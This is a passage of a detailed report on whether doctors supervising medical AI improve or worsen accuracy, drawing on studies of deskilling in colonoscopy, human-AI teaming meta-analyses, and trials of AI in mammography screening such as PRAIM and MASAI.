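People monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. AHRQ calls this automation complacency and warns that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if a model rarely makes mistakes. Athey and colleagues' model predicts a similar drop in effort even without any psychological weakness, because a doctor gains less from making an effort when a good AI serves as a backup.

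A more accurate AI can make patients safer even if the doctor reviewing it becomes less vigilant. Take a hypothetical AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, with a doctor who catches 80% of its errors. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 get a wrong AI result, the doctor corrects 80, and 20 errors remain. Suppose a better system is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the doctor has grown used to its being right and catches only 40% of its errors. The AI then makes 10 errors, the doctor corrects four, and six remain. Loss of vigilance is therefore a poor argument against using accurate AI, but a better one against relying on the doctor to catch the errors it still makes.

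The doctor also gets little practice at finding errors. With the better system, a radiologist who checks 50 X-rays a day would encounter one error every two days on average, and might never learn about the ones they missed.

Direct evidence from medicine is limited here. AHRQ relies on research into automation in general. Neither Qazi and colleagues nor Vinas and colleagues tested the effect of rare errors, because half of the cases in one trial contained errors and the labels in the other were always uninformative. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite two experiments that provide more direct evidence. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI was also looking for growths. In the other, physicians reading mammograms detected significantly less when they expected support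 from an AI. Sánchez adds that vigilance falls with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, so a reviewer may be least reliable at the end of a long shift.

### Deskilling

A doctor who pays full attention may still miss an error if the skill needed to recognise it has faded. Many lost skills do no harm. In the New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, the physician Robert Wachter gives the example that many doctors would now struggle to examine a heart without a stethoscope. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad sees AI as different because it needs long-term human oversight. A system's performance can change as conditions around it change. Even new overhead lighting can disrupt its results, and a doctor who can no longer do the task unaided may not notice.

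The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for detecting growths during colonoscopy, which they then used on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of these examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

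Because the study was observational, something else that changed that winter, such as the workload, might explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't tell whether the fall came from deskilling or from hurrying.

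The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Other details complicate the picture:

- With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is still below the 28.4% they had achieved before it arrived. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else was lowering detection with and without AI.
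- The fall was very uneven. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell furthest, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors were mainly finding fewer of the less dangerous growths.

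Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

A later study that Mori also worked on, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find that effect. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant change. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI,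 then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that last rate was not significantly different from the first, so the AI had no clear lasting effect in either direction.

This study was planned in advance and followed each doctor for longer than the Polish study did. But neither study was randomised, and in this one three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. It also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in how often doctors found them.

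Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline over three years in how well doctors at a Japanese hospital detected adenomas without AI. They installed AI in half of the hospital's endoscopy rooms and compared 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates showed no significant change.

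In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors in the same data had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggested that the AI might distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers pointed out that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. A doctor does seem unlikely to overlook something that large because of a box drawn around a small growth, but the study can't rule it out.

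*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. That is a fair description of the evidence on experienced doctors over months or a few years, but none of these studies followed doctors who learned the task with AI from the start. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, calls the risk that such doctors never develop the skill "never-skilling", according to The Week's *‘Deskilling’*.

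The clearest experiment on learning comes from outside medicine and suggests that people can finish a task with AI without learning enough to check it. Scientific American describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers carried out a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in the code, which is the skill a reviewer needs. However, one task and one quiz are limited evidence about the effects of AI over years of medical training.

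Good results with AI can hide this problem. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI devices and fell slightly at the others. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to depend on the devices, which would hide their lack of skill until the devices were taken away. A before-and-after comparison like the Polish one would not reveal this either, because trainees who have always worked with AI have no earlier detection rate.

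## Does a supervising doctor make a strong AI system better or worse?

A supervising doctor makes care more accurate only if the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce. A doctor who misses an AI's error leaves the patient no worse off than the AI alone would have, but a doctor who can overrule the AI can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The doctor rescues a share r of its errors, which means replacing a wrong output with the right one, and wrongly overrides a share w of its correct outputs. The pair is then right with probability

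a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

The first term covers the correct outputs that the doctor leaves alone, and the second covers the errors that the doctor fixes. The AI alone is right with probability a, so the doctor improves on it only if (1 − a)r is greater than aw.

If an AI reads 1,000 knee X-rays and gets 900 right, a radiologist who corrects half of its 100 errors fixes 50 readings. The radiologist improves on the AI's accuracy only if they wrongly change fewer than 50 of the 900 correct readings, or about 5.6%. That limit falls quickly as the AI improves, even if the radiologist still catches half of its errors.

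| AI's accuracy (a) | AI errors in 10,000 cases | Errors the doctor rescues (r = 0.5) | Share of correct outputs the doctor can spoil before doing net harm (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 21.4% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 0.05% |

The formula does not include the doctor's own accuracy, so a doctor who is worse than the AI on average can still improve on it by overriding it only when it is likely to be wrong. The more accurate the AI, the more selective the doctor must be. If the AI is 90% accurate, r has to be more than nine times w, and if it is 99% accurate, more than 99 times. A doctor who approves everything the AI decides has an r and a w of zero, so the pair performs exactly as well as the AI alone but costs more.

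The formula also counts every mistake equally, although some medical mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a typical rescue prevents a missed cancer, a typical wrongful override leads to an unnecessary scan, and the missed cancer is ten times as harmful. With the 90% accurate AI, the doctor could then wrongly override up to 56% of correct outputs before doing more harm than good. A hospital might therefore reasonably keep a supervisor who lowers overall accuracy but catches the worst errors.

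### Beating the doctor or beating the AI

The "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics holds that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone, an effect researchers call complementarity. Recent results contradict the theorem, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, and an older meta-analysis had already cast doubt on it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine different kinds of score, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

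| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So the AI usually helped the people, but an AI that was better than the people usually did worse with them than alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the pair did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling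 when to trust themselves over the AI, which in the formula would mean that skill raises r and lowers w.

If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital only needs to know whether doctors do better with the AI than without it, and on average they do. A hospital deciding whether it needs the doctor at all should compare the AI working with a doctor to the AI working alone.

Results varied widely around the averages, almost entirely because of real differences between experiments rather than chance. Participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. People made the final choice in more than 95% of the systems, so the meta-analysis mostly tested AI advising a human who decides. Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference. In the only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of the task beforehand, the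 pair did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The clinical evidence looks similar. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Peng Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings. Its abstract, reproduced in Fitton's *Nature* (2025), a post on a health-information forum, reports that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, and teams gained more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times by the physician Rajiva Gupta, puts the gain over clinicians alone at seven percentage points and reports that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinicians and the AI.

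There are far fewer studies to pool for LLMs. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Only two could be combined on diagnostic accuracy, and the result was compatible with anything from a very large loss to a very large gain. On combined scores for diagnosis and management, doctors with an LLM did about five points better than doctors without one, but the predicted difference in a new setting ranged from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, doctors using the LLM did not always outperform it.

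### Algorithm aversion

Automation bias lowers r because the doctor accepts wrong outputs. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is known to be more accurate, raises w. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

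The same radiologist may accept a wrong grade for one knee because it looks plausible and reject a correct grade for the next because it conflicts with a first impression. Training doctors to be more sceptical of AI may not help, since a doctor who overrides more often will probably correct more of the AI's errors (r) but also reject more of its correct answers (w). With a 90% accurate AI, training that raised r from 50% to 60% would do net harm if it raised w by more than about 1.1 percentage points.

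A trial with an older version of ChatGPT suggests that doctors can fail to use much of the good advice available to them. Barney's *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses* describes how 50 doctors at three US hospitals worked through complex written cases. Half the doctors used ChatGPT and half used conventional reference tools. The doctors with ChatGPT scored 76.3%, the others 73.7%, and ChatGPT alone more than 92%.

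Some of the 16-point gap may have a cause other than wrongful overrides. The doctors had to question the chatbot themselves, and the researchers concluded that doctors would probably benefit from training in how to do so, or from ready-made prompts. A doctor who asks a poor question may never see the answer that scored 92%, and so cannot override it. The trial is stronger evidence that giving doctors a chatbot is a poor way to use one than that doctors reject correct advice.

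### The argument that supervision will soon worsen care

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal. They argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. Once AI alone is reliably better than doctors alone, they argue, adding a doctor makes the result worse. They also argue that AI will keep improving while doctors' skills may fade. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for use in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

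Much of their evidence compares AI with unaided doctors. Medical Economics lists several of the studies:

- Physicians rated Google's AMIE, a conversational system, against doctors in 159 simulated consultations. They judged its history-taking favourably in 85% of cases and the doctors' in 50%.
- OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on a subset of 302.
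- A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians in 56 difficult cases, and spent less on tests. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a randomised trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days. Those under standard care took more than 56.

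None of these comparisons tests supervision. They show that a is high, sometimes far higher than a doctor's own accuracy, but whether a supervisor helps depends on r and w. On that question, Emanuel and his co-authors rely mainly on the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues and by Peng Liu and colleagues, along with the ChatGPT trial. These studies support a tendency that need not hold in every case. The negative average in cases like the hotel-review one came from people who received the AI's advice on every item and then decided however they liked, and a different arrangement might do better.

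In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel said that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and that the better the AI, the more likely it is that a correction is a mistake. This is right if doctors keep overriding the AI at the same rate, but they may do so less often if they grow complacent. Overrides would then cause less harm, but doctors would also catch fewer of the AI's errors, and the hospital would be paying them just to sign off on the AI's decisions.

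Emanuel and his co-authors also acknowledge in the essay that most of the evidence comes from simulations, that AI can behave unpredictably when testers try to trip it up, and that a few recent studies found physicians doing as well as AI or better, including on cases with unusual features. They accept that surgery, childbirth and other physical work will still need people. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and collaboration works best. By their reasoning, the radiologist reading the knee X-ray should stay involved.

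epocrates also points to some uneven handling of evidence. The essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, on the ground that 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. But the models behind its favourable evidence have since been replaced too. The objection counts for less than it seems to, because newer models are much stronger, so old results in AI's favour probably understate what it can now do, while old results against it may no longer hold. What old studies cannot show is how doctors behave when they supervise a system far better than the ones tested.

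Two of the four authors stand to gain if hospitals accept the argument. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These financial interests are a reason to check their choice of studies, but they don't affect the arithmetic.

### The American Medical Association's reply

The AMA also has an interest, since it represents the doctors whose work is in question. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, responded to the essay. He said he did not think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. He argued that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people, and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department.

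If a supervising doctor makes diagnoses less accurate, a patient with chest pain is worse off, even if medicine involves more than diagnosis. Patients may still prefer a human doctor, and they are entitled to that preference, but it is a reason to offer them a choice rather than to require a doctor's approval for everyone.

AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a written framework released that month with the Digital Medicine Society, is more flexible. It states that the objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today" and gives physicians five lasting responsibilities: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology and training the next generation. Clinical judgement here includes weighing competing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. The need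 for such judgement is a stronger reason to keep a doctor involved, because most of the studies above measure whether a diagnosis or plan matches a reference answer, not whether it suits the patient. It supports a doctor's role in choosing between physiotherapy and surgery much better than it supports a doctor's veto over the X-ray reading.

The AMA's positions are hard to reconcile. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies to keep AI an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker, as Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports. By October it had released the framework for AI agents, which bases clinical authority on evidence. According to Kallur, the framework covers the AI's function, the evidence that it can perform that function, the consequences of failure, what the AI may do and under what oversight, and who is accountable.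 An AI that did better without a supervisor would have a good claim to act alone under the October framework, but none under the June policies.

### When human and AI errors offset each other

A less accurate doctor can improve a strong AI's results only by being right where the AI is wrong. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens. The researchers took 2,133 written cases from an online platform, with more than 40,000 sets of diagnoses from physicians, and had five LLMs diagnose the same cases. Physicians and LLMs could each list several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood.

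The LLMs left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those failures, and groups of five physicians in 55% to 65%. Combining one physician with one LLM gave better results than either alone, even though most of the LLMs outperformed the average physician. The gain was smallest for the best LLM.

A computer combined the diagnoses by weighted vote, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to those from more accurate sources. This worked because physicians and LLMs usually named different diagnoses when both were wrong, which split the votes for wrong answers and let votes for the correct one add up.

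A supervising doctor instead has to choose between the LLM's list of diagnoses and their own. For the LLM with the fewest failures, the published figures imply that a physician listed the right diagnosis in about 30% of the cases the LLM missed, and failed to list it in about 38% of the cases the LLM got right. A physician who always substituted their own list would therefore lower accuracy from 66% to 51%. Even a physician who corrected every miss they could would outperform the LLM only if they replaced fewer than about 15% of its correct lists with wrong ones. Physicians had knowledge that could have improved the LLM's results, but giving them a veto would have been a bad way to use it.

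Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure this overlap before it adopts an LLM. Doctors would diagnose a set of the hospital's own cases without seeing the AI's answers, and the AI would diagnose the same cases. Their invented example gives these results for 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 |
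| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 |

The AI alone gets 925 right and the doctor alone gets 905. If every disagreement ended with the right answer, the pair would get 985. If the doctor always insisted, the pair would get 905, and the hospital would do better without supervision. Suppose the doctor insists in all 60 cases where only the doctor is right. For the pair to beat the AI alone, the doctor must then give way in more than 20 of the 80 cases where only the AI is right. Amoei and colleagues would instead send disagreements to an independent second clinician, which would add at least 140 reviews in this example.

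The 15 shared errors are about twice as many as would be expected if the doctor's errors and the AI's were unrelated. Such overlap is common, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that mammography lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. They also cite a software engineering experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

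Measuring precisely how much a doctor's errors overlap with an AI's would require auditing many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest a pass mark for such audits, but even a doctor and an AI with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. The researchers know of no hospital that has published such an audit for an LLM.

Doctors and AI systems can also stop making independent judgments once they work together. The physicians in Zöller and colleagues' data had not seen the LLMs' answers, but a supervising doctor has, and automation bias makes that doctor less likely to correct the AI's errors. The doctor can also influence the AI. In one trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, an LLM that answered after the doctor often repeated the doctor's whole list.

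### From written cases to patients

Nearly all of these figures come from written cases or simulations, and results in a clinic could shift in favour of either side. In a written case, somebody has already questioned the patient and decided which findings to include. A doctor in a clinic can see the knee patient wince on the stairs, which the AI may never learn about, and this should raise r. But the doctor also has less time than a study participant, which should lower it.

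The platform that Zöller and colleagues used chose cases partly for their educational value and probably left out many common, straightforward ones, so they regard their gain as an upper bound on the benefit in practice. On easy cases the AI makes fewer errors, which leaves a doctor fewer to correct but just as many chances to introduce new ones.

Even a real improvement in diagnosis may not help patients. Replying to the JAMA essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji argues that better performance on a measurable process does not necessarily mean better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM-based tool improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect the main outcome, treatment failure. His objection applies equally to studies that favour human-AI teams. *Human-AI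 Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for teams but usually measured short-term task performance rather than what happened to patients.

A trial that assigned similar patients to doctors alone, AI alone or AI with a supervising doctor, and then compared their health, would settle the question. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding back real-world tests. He also conceded that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients today, so there is no precise baseline for doctors alone.

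## Who should make the final diagnosis?

Breast-cancer screening is one of the few areas where researchers have tested AI on large numbers of real patients and then waited to find out which diagnoses were wrong. In Europe, the standard is for two radiologists to read each mammogram (breast X-ray), according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. A screening programme can therefore give an AI part of the decision. The table shows four ways to involve an AI in a diagnosis.

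| Arrangement | Who has formal authority | Who has real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader: a radiologist and the AI both read the scan | Radiologists | Mostly radiologists, though the AI can make them look again |
| Triage: the AI determines whether one or two radiologists read the scan | Radiologists | Radiologists on the finding, the AI on how much human attention it gets |
| Clearing: the AI reports normal scans and radiologists read the rest | The programme that authorised the AI, for cleared scans; radiologists for the rest | For cleared scans, the AI and whoever sets its cut-off |
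| Issuing the diagnosis: the AI gives the patient a result | The clinic that authorised the device, for one disease | The AI, until a specialist examines the patients it refers |

Clearing scans and issuing diagnoses both cross Liu and Liu's delegation boundary, because nobody approves the individual result.

### AI as the second reader

In Germany, if either of the two radiologists reading a mammogram finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and recall the woman for more tests if the suspicion remains. An AI that replaces one of the two can refer a scan for that discussion, but cannot recall or clear anyone by itself. A Swedish team that tried this in 2023 found that an AI with one radiologist did about as well as two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

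*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first radiologist to read each scan caught 43.7%, with specificities of 94.3% and 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low partly because the study counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the scan. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI raised detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. But when 12 sites ran the system on new cases without acting on its output, the new data differed enough from the old that the AI needed new cut-offs. With the old cut-offs, a hospital would have got a different balance of missed cancers and false alarms.

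The AI had less power in the German PRAIM study, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). The radiologist read each mammogram first. If the radiologist called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the spot and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists accepted the alerts on 1,077 of the 2,233 scans where they appeared, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Since the radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, they seem to have kept real as well as formal authority. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether they were right to reject them.

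PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. However, the study was observational, and radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI. Some used the AI software for scans it had already tagged as normal and their usual software for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this in their analysis, and the result held up in several checks. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm.

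### AI that determines how many radiologists look

The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence because it was randomised. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for 105,934 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI scored the risk of each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

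| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI support would raise interval cancers by more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI support passed that test, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, with AI support, radiologists also did 44% less reading work and found 29% more cancers at screening.

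The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones.

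A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, but the AI decided whether a woman got a second reader. Under standard double reading, every woman gets one. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening and that women who attend it notice no difference.

### AI that clears normal scans

In September 2026, Vara, the German company whose AI the PRAIM radiologists used, announced that its software was the first breast-screening AI certified to report mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. The certificate is a CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the EU, and covers the software as a class IIb device, the second-highest of four risk classes. At least one radiologist still reads every scan that the AI does not clear, and national guidelines determine whether a screening programme may let the AI clear scans on its own.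 In 2025, the product register Grand Challenge listed no FDA clearance for Vara's software.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. If a system with 97% sensitivity decides which scans radiologists read, it will send them about 58 of the cancers and clear about two without any human seeing the scans.

Radiologists also miss cancers in scans they read. At the 73.8% sensitivity of double reading in MASAI, two radiologists who read every scan would find 44 of the 60 cancers. If they read only the scans that the AI had not cleared, with the same sensitivity, they would find 43. They could make up the difference by raising their sensitivity on those scans to about 76%.

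If radiologists did not read the scans that AI tags as normal, they would have more time for the rest. In PRAIM, the AI tagged 56.7% of scans as normal, but radiologists read them anyway. For every 10,000 women screened, two readers would spend about 120 hours on the tagged scans, at the measured average of 39 seconds per reading. That is enough to give the remaining scans about three-quarters more time. Reading the tagged scans led to 66 recalls and found one cancer per 10,000 women screened. In the terms used earlier for doctors who supervise AI, the radiologists made one rescue for every 67 wrongful overrides. A programme that considers a missed cancer 100 times as bad as a needless recall might still want radiologists to read every scan.

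Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. But PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, not autonomous clearing, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out. Bunk, the study's second author, co-founded Vara.

PRAIM also can't show how many cancers the AI would clear. Only 45 of the 2,881 known cancers were in tagged scans, which suggests a sensitivity of 98.4%, but neither number includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The tag may have made such misses more likely. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged scans in the group with AI support and 2.3 in the group without it. They typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged scan, compared with 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. The difference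 in detection is consistent with automation bias, but it is based on only 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, and could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their scans.

Vara's main safeguard is a monitoring system that tracks equipment changes and daily performance at each site. If either moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every scan. This would probably catch the kind of shift that affected Google's system. It is less suited to catching missed cancers, which may take two years to surface. The monitoring system also sets each site's cut-off, so in practice Vara has considerable authority over which women get a human reader.

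Europe also allows an AI to clear chest X-rays. ChestLink reports and signs off adult chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal and sends the rest to radiologists, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. ChestLink also holds a class IIb certificate, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. In a Danish study of 1,529 patients, ChestLink could have spared radiologists up to 28% of normal X-rays, and the researchers found no major mistakes, AuntMinnie reported in 2023. A sample of that size could contain none even if the true rate were about one in 500. The developer, Oxipit, recommends that each hospital test the system on its own past X-rays, then run it under supervision, before letting it report alone.

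A comparable US product, Cognita CXR, leaves the decision with radiologists, who review and finalise its preliminary findings. AuntMinnie reports that it has the FDA's "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not clear a device for sale.

### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

Clearing is one form of a broader proposal by the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol. They want AI and radiologists to do separate jobs instead of both reading every case. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three versions:

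- **AI first:** the AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the image.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the image, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

Only case allocation necessarily takes diagnoses away from the radiologist. In the other two arrangements, the AI gains influence mainly through what it includes in a summary or draft.

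Rajpurkar and Topol argue that merging human and AI judgement leads to automation bias and to "automation neglect", in which doctors give AI too little weight, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Rajpurkar's team found such neglect in a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one common measure, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy. Its help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. In a keynote summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026), Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and radiologists read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

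This is a form of deferral, in which the AI passes uncertain cases to a human. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) tested deferral on chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read first and deferred to physicians when unsure, and 82.4% when physicians read first and deferred to the AI. The AI alone reached 84.7% and physicians alone 80.8%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The AI could have settled up to 79% of cases without a physician.

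Deferral works only if the AI tends to be unsure about the cases it gets wrong. If it is confidently wrong, nobody sees the mistake. Separating the roles also loses the benefit that Zöller and colleagues found in combining independent diagnoses from physicians and LLMs.

Rajpurkar, a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, has a commercial interest in the question. With the company's own CT product, certified in the EU in November 2026, a physician still reviews the entire scan, which is more cautious than the proposal.

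### AI that issues the diagnosis

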